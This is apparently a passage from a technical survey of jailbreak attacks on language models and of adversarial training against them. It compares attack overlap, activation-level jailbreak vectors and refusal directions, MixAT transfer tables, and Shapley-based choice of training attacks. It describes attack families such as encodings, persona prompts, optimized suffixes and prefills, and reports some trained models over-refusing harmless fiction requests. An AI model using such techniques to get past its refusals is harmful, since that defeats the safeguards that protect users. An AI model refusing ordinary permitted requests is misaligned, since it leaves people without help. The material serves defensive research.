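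In the larger test by Wei and colleagues, which used 317 requests, the two strongest combination attacks on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 87% and 89% of the requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 99%. (The 99% covers three attacks, but the third never worked on Claude.) Both therefore succeeded on about 87 + 89 − 99 = 77%, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 77/99, or 0.78. Unrelated attacks with the same success rates would have an overlap of 0.79. Yet one of these combinations contains every ingredient of the other, so a developer who relied on overlap beyond chance would wrongly conclude that two versions of nearly the same attack were unrelated.

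Part of the explanation may be that an attack can fail without the model refusing. One combination failed on 11% of requests, but the model clearly refused only 3% and gave unclear responses, such as off-topic ones, to the other 8%. The unclear responses reflect the difficulty of the prompt more than the strength of the model's safety training. Recording them separately from refusals would make the comparison more informative.

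The number of attempts also affects how much two attacks appear to overlap. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten answers to every attacked request. They call the average harmfulness score the attack's strength on that request, and the highest score its success. Suppose two unrelated attacks each have a 30% chance of working on any request in a single try. Their expected Jaccard overlap is 0.18 after one try. After ten independent tries, each attack has broken about 97% of the requests, and the overlap is 0.95. Comparing average strengths request by request avoids most of this problem.

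Even in a careful comparison, two unrelated attacks may share many successes simply because the model barely guards against some of the requests.

### The case for a shared mechanism inside the model

With an open model, a developer can also look at how an attack changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer uses to represent the prompt. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared activations for 25 types of attack and 352 harmful requests. They used four open chatbots with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Vicuna, one Qwen model and one MPT model.

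For each attack type that worked well on a model, they recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of the prompt, with and without the attack, and averaged the difference over many requests. This average is a jailbreak vector, the direction in which the attack moves the model's internal state. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and all scored above 0.

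Ball and colleagues then tested whether a jailbreak vector from one type of attack could stop other types. They took 20 successful attacks of each type and subtracted the vector from the model's activations while it processed the text. On average across all the types tested, including the vector's own, between 0% and 14% of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the model and the vector. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length instead, 57% to 71% still succeeded. The vector for optimized suffixes, which read as gibberish, stopped every attack in the tests on three models. When they added jailbreak vectors to the activations for plain harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

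The effect carried over between attacks that exploit competing objectives and attacks that exploit mismatched generalization. But the study left out Base64 and a similar letter-substitution code, so it didn't test some of the clearest cases of mismatched generalization.

The cosine similarities are less telling than they look, because every jailbreak vector subtracts the same thing. Let x and y be the average activations under two attacks and b the average for the plain requests. The vectors are x − b and y − b, and anything common to all three averages cancels out. Suppose that what remains of x, y and b has length 1 in each case and that the three are at right angles, so the attacks have nothing in common. Then

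(x − b) · (y − b) = b · b = 1,

each difference has length √2, and the cosine similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. This is the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues found. Real activations won't fit the assumptions exactly, but a similarity of about 0.5 could arise from the shared baseline alone.

The steering results are stronger evidence because they show an effect on behaviour. But subtracting x − b also adds b, which makes the internal state more like that of a plain harmful request, and the model refuses those. The attacks may therefore share only the result of moving the model out of the state in which it refuses, and they could do this by different mechanisms.

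Ball and colleagues have some direct evidence about that result. In most of the models, successful attacks weakened an internal signal that normally distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but the amount of weakening didn't match the success rates. One persona attack succeeded 97% of the time on the Qwen model while changing the signal relatively little, and the researchers conclude that attacks may also succeed in other ways.

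Their main steering test used only successful jailbreaks, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would also have done well. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) includes harmless prompts in a related test. Its method uses internal patterns learned from earlier prompts to disrupt the model's processing of suspicious ones. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact, so the patterns separate many attacks from ordinary use. The paper proposes learning from more diverse styles of jailbreak to catch more of the rest, which suggests that the patterns depend partly on the attacks they were learned from.

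### The case for distinct mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the attack would succeed. On attack types seen in training, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

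To test the probes on new types of attack, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks and left out one at a time. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79% across the models and kinds of probe, where guessing would give 50%. Only Ministral-8B, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning, stayed above 70% with every kind of probe. They infer that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt, but they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes failed to find.

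Some of the failures may only mean that the probes' cut-off between success and failure was wrong for the new attack. The probes learned from data in which half of the attacks succeeded, while the tests on new types seem to have used all 300 requests for each attack, whatever its success rate. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the best attack worked only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The probes averaged between 55% and 64% accuracy, so they evidently predicted far too many successes. A probe with the wrong cut-off can make this mistake even if it ranks the requests in the right order.

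Angell and colleagues use AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. If the probes had a high AUROC on new attacks, their low accuracy would be weak evidence of distinct mechanisms. Successes are also scarce, which leaves the probes few positive examples to learn from. The probes transferred best on Ministral-8B, which had a median success rate of 26% across the attacks, compared with 2% to 10% for the other models.

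Earlier work had found a single direction in a model's activations that seemed to control refusal, because removing it made the model answer harmful requests. Yu, Do and colleagues build their adversarial training on that idea. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They optimized each direction so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones without otherwise changing its behaviour.

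They found cones of such directions, meaning that any mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts also controls refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions in all the models tested. Removing one direction could weaken another in later layers even when the two were at right angles, so they searched for directions that barely affected each other at any layer, and found several. Removing more of these at once from a small Gemma model made it answer more harmful requests, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original single direction.

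A prompt can suppress at least one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized suffixes to suppress the first independent direction, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Different attacks could therefore work by suppressing different directions. But these suffixes were designed to target a direction, so the experiment doesn't show that existing families such as role-play and encoding suppress different ones.

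### Whether the two sides disagree

The studies measure different things, and most of their results are compatible. Ball and colleagues ask whether an intervention derived from one attack also stops others. Kirch and colleagues ask whether the signs that predict success for some attacks also predict it for a new one. The work on refusal directions counts the ways a model's refusal can fail. A single intervention could stop all of the attacks by restoring refusal, even if they get past it in different ways and the signs that predict success for one don't predict it for another.

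Kirch and colleagues trained one kind of probe on all the attack types together and used it to steer the models away from compliance. The average rate of harmful answers to 100 plain requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, compared with 11.8% after fine-tuning on the same data.

Ball and colleagues expect the part of an attack's effect that is common to all attacks to support more general defences, while Kirch and colleagues doubt that this part is large or simple enough. A direct test would apply both methods to the same models and attacks, remove the shared baseline from the vectors, and score the probes by AUROC.

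Even then, the result would not measure how useful an attack is for training. Steering changes activations from outside, while safety training changes the model in whatever way lowers the loss. When attacks share a mechanism, the model may learn to restore a general refusal signal, which would protect against many of them, or it may learn to recognize the wording of the attack used in training. Claude's refusal of harmless role-play looks like the second outcome.

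*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, by Angell and colleagues, is about transfer between models, not between attacks, so it isn't part of this dispute, though its title may suggest it is. They ran 33 attack strategies on 313 requests and 20 open models, and compared the models by how similarly they represent harmless prompts. When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. For dissimilar pairs, the prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor.

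They also fine-tuned some models to imitate another model's harmless answers, which made the two more alike and jailbreaks transfer better. They take this as evidence that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text generally, not merely a gap in safety training. A developer may therefore be able to run the screens on a small model closely related to the target, but results from an unrelated model need checking.

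### Using a screen to order the tests

It makes sense to use the screens to choose which training tests to run first, and to use the results of those tests to judge which attacks are redundant. Testing attacks in the wrong order wastes some time, but dropping an attack because of a screen can leave open a weakness that the developer may never discover.

With ten families and enough compute for, say, 15 pairs, a developer could begin with pairs of attacks that work on the current model but differ in technique, in the requests they break and in their internal effects. Pairs that look similar on some screens and different on others should come next, such as two encodings that break different requests more often than chance would predict. Most pairs that look alike in every respect can wait, but the first batch should include a few so that the developer can check whether similarity predicts a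 negative interaction. If the similar pairs overlap no more than the dissimilar ones, the screen isn't working for that model and defence, and a random order would do as well.

An attack that fails on the current model can move to the end of the list, but it should stay on it. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Base64 succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-3.5, which mostly couldn't understand it, and 34% on the more capable GPT-4.

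## Testing whether training on one attack protects against another

Screening an undefended model can suggest that two attacks are redundant, but confirming this requires training. The basic test is to train a copy of the model on one attack and then test it against all the others. If a copy trained on role-play attacks also refuses encoded requests, encoding may add little to a training set that already includes role-play.

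### Building a transfer table

The developer trains a separate copy of the model on each attack family, using the same harmful requests, harmless examples and number of training steps each time. They then test every copy against every attack, using requests that were not in the training data. The attack success rates go in a transfer table, with a row for each copy and a column for each test attack. An extra row gives the undefended model's rates as a baseline, and an extra column records how many harmless requests each copy still answers. With ten attack families, the developer trains ten copies and measures 110 success rates, including the baseline.

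The single-attack rows don't measure the effect of training on two attacks together, so the developer next trains copies of the model on pairs of attacks. Testing these copies can take more computing time than training them. *MixAT* estimates that optimizing suffixes for 240 requests would take six days per model on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 40 requests take a day per model, or eight weeks for the 56 models needed to cover every pair among ten attack families. Most developers will have to use the single-attack rows and the screens to choose which pairs to try.

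Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, built an early large table showing how training an image classifier on one attack affects its robustness to others. They used 32 attacks, covering five types of distortion at several strengths each. Training on strong elastic warping, which bends the image, made a classifier better at recognizing strongly warped images but worse under every other type of attack. They also compared two common attacks, one that limits the total change to an image and one that limits the change to each pixel. Training on the first protected slightly less against the per-pixel attack than training on the per-pixel attack itself, but protected more against everything else.

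Kang and colleagues warn that comparing a weak version of one attack with a strong version of another can hide transfer or make it appear where there is none. They therefore tested a range of strengths and drew only conclusions that held across it. For jailbreaks, strength corresponds roughly to the number of attempts or search steps the attacker gets, and a developer should set that number before comparing rows.

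Attacks that adapt to their target also have to be rerun against each trained copy, because reusing old prompts can considerably overstate the protection. PAIR, for example, rewords a request in response to the model's refusals. *MixAT* tested one defended version of Zephyr-7B with PAIR prompts written against the undefended model, and 15.0% of them succeeded. When PAIR ran directly against the defended model, it succeeded on 55.0% of requests.

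### Reading rows and columns

A convenient measure of transfer from training attack a to test attack b is the share of b's successes that the training removes:

transfer(a → b) = 1 − (success rate of b after training on a) / (success rate of b before training).

A value of 1 means that training on a stops b completely, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it makes b more successful. Dividing by b's success rate before training makes columns comparable when some test attacks are much stronger than others, but the ratio becomes unreliable if that rate is low.

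Training on attack a can protect against attack b even when training on b doesn't protect against a. In that case, b is redundant in a training set that already includes a, but a is still worth adding to a set that includes b. *Active Attacks* (2025) found this pattern among programs that generate attack prompts automatically. A model trained on prompts from the paper's own generator blocked the other generators' attacks, but in most cases, more than 30% of that generator's attacks got past models trained on the others' prompts.

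Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, ran a similar test with four generators, fine-tuning a model on attacks from one and testing it with attacks from another. Their own generator's attacks were also the most effective, both at breaking models and as training data. It had found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for the method it improves on. This variety could plausibly explain why protection transfers in only one direction, since a varied collection can contain most of what a narrow one does. However, both papers compare a new method with its competitors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

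Transfer can even help in one direction and do harm in the other. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied several unwanted behaviours in Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, including compliance with jailbreaks and a tendency to sound distressed after a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Training on jailbreaks lowered the average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81 on a ten-point scale, but training on frustration raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Both runs used the kind of consistency training that Irpan and colleagues applied to jailbreaks.

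Gautam and colleagues suggest that frustration training taught the model to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response when it should refuse. Frustration isn't a jailbreak family, so the result doesn't show how often two families conflict. But it does show why a developer can't test one direction and assume the same result in the other.

In their table, jailbreaks succeeded 49% of the time before training on jailbreaks and 51% after, even though that training helped with frustration. When training on an attack doesn't lower that attack's own success rate, the first things to check are whether the training worked at all and whether the test resembles it. The score for prefills, another name for affirmative prefixes, measures the extra compliance that the prefill causes, so it can improve simply because the model complies more without one. Frustration training lowered this score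 from 0.52 to 0.40, but it also made jailbreaks far more successful, so the lower score may not be a real gain in safety.

### Three ingredients and seven tests

*MixAT* is a good example for working through a transfer table because it has results for two training ingredients separately, together, and with a third added.

The first component is paraphrasing. A language model rewrites each harmful request in a persuasive form, using one of 40 strategies picked at random. Generating the paraphrases costs less than a dollar per training run.

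The second ingredient disturbs the numbers by which the model represents the text. A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The training program shifts the embeddings of a request x in whatever direction makes the harmful answer more likely:

find δ that maximizes log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here E(x) stands for the embeddings of the request, δ is the shift and ε, set at 0.075, limits its size. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) takes ten small steps towards the best δ and then trains the model to refuse despite it. The shifted embeddings generally match no real words, so no user could type them. Finding them takes little compute because the program can adjust the numbers continuously, whereas a suffix search has to try actual tokens.

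The training mixture that includes optimized suffixes is 45% paraphrases, 45% plain requests and 10% suffixes, with continuous shifts applied to all three. The suffix search runs for 100 steps in training and 500 in testing.

The tests use 40 HarmBench requests. The six attacks are persuasive paraphrase (PAP), two methods that repeatedly rewrite a request (TAP and PAIR), a genetic search that starts from existing jailbreaks (AutoDAN), optimized suffixes, and jailbreaks written by people. The table gives the success rates on Zephyr-7B in percent. The averages are calculated from the seven test columns, and the last column is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

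| Training | Plain | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Suffix | Human-written | Average | Worst case | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 7.5 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 21.1 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT, retrained (continuous) | 0.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
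| PAP-AT (paraphrases) | 17.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 22.1 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DUALAT (both, separately) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MIXAT (continuous on top of paraphrases) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MIXAT + GCG (suffixes added) | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

R2D2, a method from Mazeika and colleagues, trains a model on a pool of suffixes. The resulting model resisted every suffix in the test, but persuasive paraphrases (PAP) still succeeded 65.0% of the time. Training on paraphrases instead reduced PAP's success rate to 2.5%, but suffixes still succeeded 55.0% of the time. By the measure above, transfer is 0.26 from suffixes to paraphrases and 0.35 from paraphrases to suffixes, so neither kind of training makes the other redundant.

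The R2D2 row doesn't isolate what suffixes add, because its training recipe differs from the others and ran for 2,000 steps, compared with 300 for paraphrase training. The name R2D2 also covers more than one recipe. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses an R2D2 baseline that trains in rounds, each of which adds new attacks to a growing pool and fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them clean. A developer therefore can't safely compare R2D2 results across papers.

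### One pair, two verdicts

Paraphrases and continuous shifts are the pair from the earlier example, which looks complementary on the worst-case rate and redundant on the average. The average success rate is 90.0% without a defence, 22.1% after training on paraphrases, 17.1% after continuous training and 6.1% after both. With v as one minus the average rate, the interaction is

0.939 − 0.779 − 0.829 + 0.100 = −0.569.

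Paraphrases alone lower the average by 68 percentage points, but they lower it by only 11 after continuous training. By this measure, the two overlap heavily.

Paraphrases lower the worst-case rate by 22.5 points alone and by 45 points, twice as much, after continuous training. The interaction on this rate is therefore +0.225.

The difference arises because paraphrase training leaves the model open to suffixes and human-written jailbreaks, while continuous training leaves it open to PAIR, TAP and PAP, as the columns show. Each kind of training protects against many of the attacks that the other misses.

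Even the apparent overlap in the averages is mostly a ceiling effect. If each ingredient removed its usual share of failures independently of the other, the average after both would be

90.0 × (22.1 / 90.0) × (17.1 / 90.0) ≈ 4.2%.

That alone would give an interaction of −0.55, nearly all of the −0.57 in the data. The measured rate of 6.1% is slightly above the predicted 4.2%, so there is some real overlap, but much less than the raw interaction suggests. For the worst case, the same calculation predicts 52.3%, far above the measured 22.5%.

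Llama3-8B shows the same reversal, with an interaction of −0.11 on the average and +0.25 on the worst case, again calculated from the published columns. The two models started from very different levels of safety, with average rates of 90.0% and 48.2%, so the reversal is less likely to be specific to Zephyr.

The difference in training length doesn't explain the interaction either. The retrained CAT model was trained for 760 steps and the paraphrase model for 300. *MixAT* also includes a CAT run on the shorter schedule, with a worst-case rate of 75.0%. Using that run raises the worst-case interaction from 0.225 to 0.30. The average rate barely changes, at 16.8%.

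A model trained on the pair answers only 47.2% of the harmless requests, which makes the pair less attractive. Nearly all of this over-refusal comes with continuous training, since a model trained that way alone answers 50.0%, while one trained only on paraphrases answers 94.0%. If v weights worst-case safety at 0.8 and answering harmless requests at 0.2, the interaction is still positive, at +0.18. But a developer who can't accept so many refusals may prefer paraphrases alone.

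The average also depends on which attacks are in the suite. The suite above has only one column for optimized suffixes. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tests its models with four suffix attacks and two attacks that work on the whole prompt. Paraphrase training would probably have a much worse average on that suite, since suffixes are among the attacks it protects against least.

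### Guessing a pair from its single rows

A developer with only the single-attack rows can make a rough forecast for a pair by taking the lower success rate in each column. For paraphrases and continuous training on Zephyr, this gives 0, 2.5, 5.0, 15.0, 0, 12.5 and 0, an average of 5.0%. The worst-case rate can't be lower than the highest column or higher than the sum of the columns, so its forecast is between 15.0% and 35.0%. For DUALAT, the measured average is 6.1% and the measured worst-case rate is 22.5%.

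For Llama3-8B, the forecast is an average of 7.5% and a worst case between 22.5% and 52.5%. The measured values are 8.9% and 37.5%. In both models, the pair performed roughly as one would expect if each ingredient kept its own strengths. The worst-case synergy is valuable to the defender, but it doesn't require the two ingredients to strengthen each other inside the model.

Two pairs are too few to establish the rule, and the rule assumes that training on one attack doesn't undo the protection from another. It is most useful for choosing which pairs to train on first. Pairs whose rows are weak in different columns are more promising than pairs whose rows are weak in the same ones.

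### What the suffixes cost

Adding suffixes to the other two ingredients halves the worst-case rate on Zephyr, a drop of 7.5 percentage points. It also raises the estimated cost of training on one H200 processor from $10.6 to $80.2, or $9.3 for each percentage point, and the time from about two hours to 16.

Continuous shifts are far cheaper to add than suffixes. Moving from PAP-AT to MIXAT, both trained on two A100 processors, raises the estimated cost from $8.9 to $11.2 and lowers the worst case from 77.5% to 15.0%, which is less than four cents per percentage point. Measuring cost per point favors the shifts because they were added first, leaving the suffixes only 15 points to remove. As a share of the failures that remained at each step, the shifts removed about four fifths for $2.3, while the suffixes removed half for $69.6.

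The suffixes look redundant judging by the average success rate, which falls only from 2.5% to 2.1%. The success rate for the suffixes themselves drops from 12.5% to 2.5%, but the rates for PAIR, TAP and plain requests rise slightly. Each rise is one or two requests out of 40, which may well be noise.

A developer of a 7-billion-parameter model could afford these sums, but the ratio matters more as models grow. For Qwen2.5-14B, adding suffixes raises the estimated cost from $30.2 to $242.7, again about eight times as much, and lowers the worst-case figure by ten points. *MixAT* leaves suffixes out of its standard recipe because of this extra cost.

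The paper's text gives the starting rate as 12.5%, but its main table gives 15.0%, possibly because the figure in the text leaves out the human-written jailbreaks. Without them, suffixes are the only attack that still succeeds against the MIXAT model, so the worst-case rate equals the suffix rate of 12.5%. A separate table that omits the human-written jailbreaks does give 12.5%. The 7.5% rate after adding suffixes covers all seven tests, so the gain from adding them should be measured from 15.0%.

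### Combining attacks in one example

DUALAT and MIXAT contain the same two ingredients but combine them differently. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x, and B is the set of allowed continuous shifts, the training inputs come from

DUALAT: R(x) ∪ {E(x) + δ : δ in B}

MIXAT: {E(x′) + δ : x′ in R(x), δ in B}.

DUALAT uses the two attacks in separate batches, some with paraphrases and others with shifted versions of the plain request. MIXAT combines the attacks by applying the shift to a paraphrase. In the standard recipe, it does this in half the batches and shifts the plain request in the other half, so the model is still trained to refuse direct requests.

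Composition gave a lower worst-case rate on both models with a full comparison, at 15.0% versus 22.5% on Zephyr and 25.0% versus 37.5% on Llama3-8B. *MixAT* also varied the share of batches with paraphrases from 10% to 90% on Zephyr. MIXAT did better at eight of the nine settings, and its worst-case rate averaged 13.9%, compared with 37.8% for DUALAT. At the 70% setting, DUALAT did better, with 15.0% compared with 20.0% for MIXAT.

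When every training example starts from a paraphrase, adding a continuous shift to each one lowers the worst-case rate from 77.5% to 12.5%. The share of harmless requests the model answers barely changes, from 94.0% to 93.6%. The heavy over-refusal of continuous training may therefore come mainly from applying shifts to plain requests. This interpretation is tentative because the over-refusal score varied widely between training runs with the same settings.

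Training on paraphrases with Qwen2.5-32B is an extreme case of a valuable ingredient that looks worthless alone. It left the worst-case attack success rate at 100%, the same as with no defence, and raised AutoDAN's success rate from 17.5% to 55.0%, which is negative transfer between two jailbreak attacks. Continuous training alone lowered the worst-case rate to 82.5%, and MIXAT, which combines the two, lowered it to 7.5%. Paraphrases therefore have a gain of zero by themselves and a marginal value of 0.75 when added to continuous training.

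The results of training on each attack alone poorly predict the result of combining them here. Continuous training has the lower rate in every column, so the forecast for the pair would be no better than continuous training alone, with a worst case of at least 65%. Combining the attacks must have added protection that neither provides alone. *MixAT* attributes its advantage to the larger region of possible attacks that a shifted paraphrase can reach. Its evidence is a comparison of a few example prompts, which is suggestive at best. Still, a test that puts the attacks in separate batches can undervalue a pair that works better when combined in the same example.

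### Changing only the training attacks

Most published results come from training setups that differ in more than their attacks, which makes it hard to say what caused a difference in transfer. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) kept the training pipeline fixed and changed only the source of the attacks. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on prompts from PAIR, and another trained on rewrites from a language model that had learned to attack by trial and error, without any jailbreak templates to imitate. This attacker's reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the refusal and one for keeping the original intent, so a harmless rewrite earned nothing even if the model answered it.

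The tests used PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into low-resource languages, on 100 requests from each of two collections. Instead of counting successes, Markasserithodi and colleagues scored each answer by

(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate how convincing and specific the answer is on scales from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and a fully convincing and specific harmful answer scores 1.

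Training on PAIR alone lowered the mean score by 28.6%, and training on the broader rewrites lowered it by 43.2%. The PAIR-trained model did well against PAIR but much less well against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. The comparison between the two models favours the PAIR-trained one, because it had trained on one of the five test attacks, while all five were new to the other model.

The experiment by Markasserithodi and colleagues shows that one varied source of attacks transferred better than one narrow source, on a single model. This is weaker than their conclusion that their attacker discovered basic techniques that many jailbreaks share. To find out whether trial-and-error discovery matters, they would also need to train on an equally varied mixture of known attacks.

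The broader training also transferred unevenly. On the first collection of requests, it lowered the score by 50.8% for AutoDAN and 28.3% for PAIR. For translation, the score fell slightly on one collection and rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on the other, where the refusal rate dropped from 92% to 77%. These scores are still low, but the increase is a reason to keep a column for languages even when the mean improves.

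Over-refusal can help show what carried over from one attack to another. The trained model answered 96% of XSTest's harmless questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of its harmless questions set in contexts such as games and fiction. It had apparently learned to refuse requests with fictional framing, which many jailbreaks use. That would protect against several attacks at once, and it would also explain why the model became much less useful for writing stories. High transfer and refusals concentrated in one style of harmless request together suggest that the model responds more to how a request is worded than to whether its purpose is harmful.

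### Repeating the table on other requests

Transfer from suffixes to PAIR differed greatly between two sets of requests. In the R2D2 row, PAIR's success rate falls from 97.5% to 7.5%, a transfer of 0.92. When *MixAT* repeated some of the tests on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, PAIR succeeded 87.5% of the time against R2D2 and 90.0% against the undefended model, a transfer of 0.03. The paraphrase-trained model resisted PAIR better on the XSTest requests than on the first set, and PAIR succeeded on only 2.5% of them.

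R2D2 may have learned to refuse requests worded like those in HarmBench, whose authors also developed R2D2. This is consistent with a separate test of 40 harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests, in which R2D2 answered only 30.0% and MIXAT answered 97.5%. A developer should rerun the relevant columns on requests from another source before concluding from such a row that PAIR is redundant.

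Changing the attacks in the suite can matter just as much. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) retested the version of MIXAT with suffixes on 100 requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench. They gave all the methods they compared the same number of training updates and sampled several answers to each prompt. The worst-case rates were 77% on Llama3-8B and 75% on Qwen2.5-14B, mostly because of a single attack. In the original tests, the rates were 15.0% and 5.0% respectively.

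The requests, the judge and the training run also changed, so the gap isn't due to the extra attacks alone. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training often misses simple, natural variations of a request, such as putting it in the past tense or another language, because it focuses on worst-case changes to a small set of examples. If they are right, a developer should give these simple variations their own columns in the transfer table, even if they look weak next to an optimized attack.

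## Scoring attacks and choosing a set under a budget

A transfer table shows how well training on one attack protects against another, but a developer who can train on only four of ten attack families still has to choose which four. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of scoring attacks individually with methods that measure whole sets, and found that the highest-scoring attacks often make a poor set. The earlier invented example, in which attacks A and B largely duplicate each other while C adds something new, shows why.

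### Three scores for one attack

An attack has a different marginal value for every set it could join, so a score has to combine these values into one number. In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) write a class of scores as weighted averages of marginal values. The gain from an attack alone puts all the weight on the empty set. The loss from removing the attack from the full set puts all the weight on the set of all other attacks.

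The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation, spreads the weight over every set. For an attack a in a list of n attacks, it is

φ(a) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain a, and |S| is the number of attacks in S. In words: add the attacks one at a time in some order, note how much v rises when a joins, and average over all possible orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the attacks in S come before a. Zhou and colleagues call the result AttackSHAP when the items are jailbreak attacks.

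Three attacks can join in six orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| B, C, A | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| C, A, B | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| C, B, A | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.228 | 0.208 | 0.183 |

Each row adds up to 0.62, the value of the full set, and so do the averages. The Shapley value therefore divides the total exactly among the attacks. The other two scores don't, since the gains from each attack alone add up to 0.93 and the losses from removing each attack from the full set add up to 0.26.

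For a developer who has room for two attacks, the scores lead to different choices.

| Score | A | B | C | Top two | v of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain alone | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 | A and B | 0.42 |
| Loss from the full set | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | A and C | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | 0.228 | 0.208 | 0.183 | A and B | 0.42 |

The Shapley value accounts for the overlap between A and B by giving each much less than its gain alone. It still ranks both above C, so it selects the same poor pair as the gain alone. The loss from the full set happens to select the best pair here, but with room for only one attack, it would select C, which is worth 0.15 alone, over A, which is worth 0.40.

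The Shapley value can also err in the opposite direction, by leaving out a failure mode. Suppose a list contains the same attack under three names, and any one copy gives a gain of 0.40. Two unrelated attacks add 0.15 and 0.14 whatever else is in the set. The credit for the repeated attack is split equally among its copies, so each has a Shapley value of 0.133. Choosing the two highest-scoring attacks therefore selects the unrelated ones, for a total gain of 0.29, while one copy and the better unrelated attack would give 0.55. Lists of jailbreaks often contain near-duplicates under different names, and merging them before scoring would change the ranking.

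### Why the top scorers can make a poor set

Researchers faced this problem earlier with ordinary training data. Data Shapley, a 2019 method, assigns each training example a value by treating it as a player in a game whose payoff is the trained model's accuracy. Researchers commonly use the method to select the examples with the highest values, but this did much better than random selection in some experiments and no better in others.

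Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. A list of n items has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, and the Shapley calculation reduces the values of those sets to n scores, so very different value functions can produce identical scores. Their example applies directly to attacks. In one case, three attacks each cover a different third of the failure modes, so any pair is worth 2/3. In another, attacks 1 and 2 both cover the same two thirds and attack 3 covers the rest, so attacks 1 and 2 together are worth 2/3, while 1 and 3 together are worth 1. Every attack has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the scores that attacks 1 and 2 are redundant in the second case.

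A worst-case proof shows that, if v can be any function, no rule that uses only the Shapley values can guarantee better results than guessing when comparing two sets. The same holds for the loss from the full set and some related scores. A real v is more orderly than an arbitrary function.

Wang and colleagues also identify conditions under which the ranking finds the best set. One is that the data mixes good and bad examples, such as correctly and wrongly labelled data, and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers v. Another is that each item has a fixed weight and v is an increasing function of the set's total weight. They call such functions monotonically transformed modular.

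Attacks that work independently meet this condition because their effects add up on the −ln(1 − v) scale, which corrects for the ceiling effect. Choosing the attacks with the highest Shapley values then gives the best set for any set size, even though returns diminish steeply. With ten attacks that each stop half of the requests, the last one added contributes only about 0.2% of what it would contribute alone.

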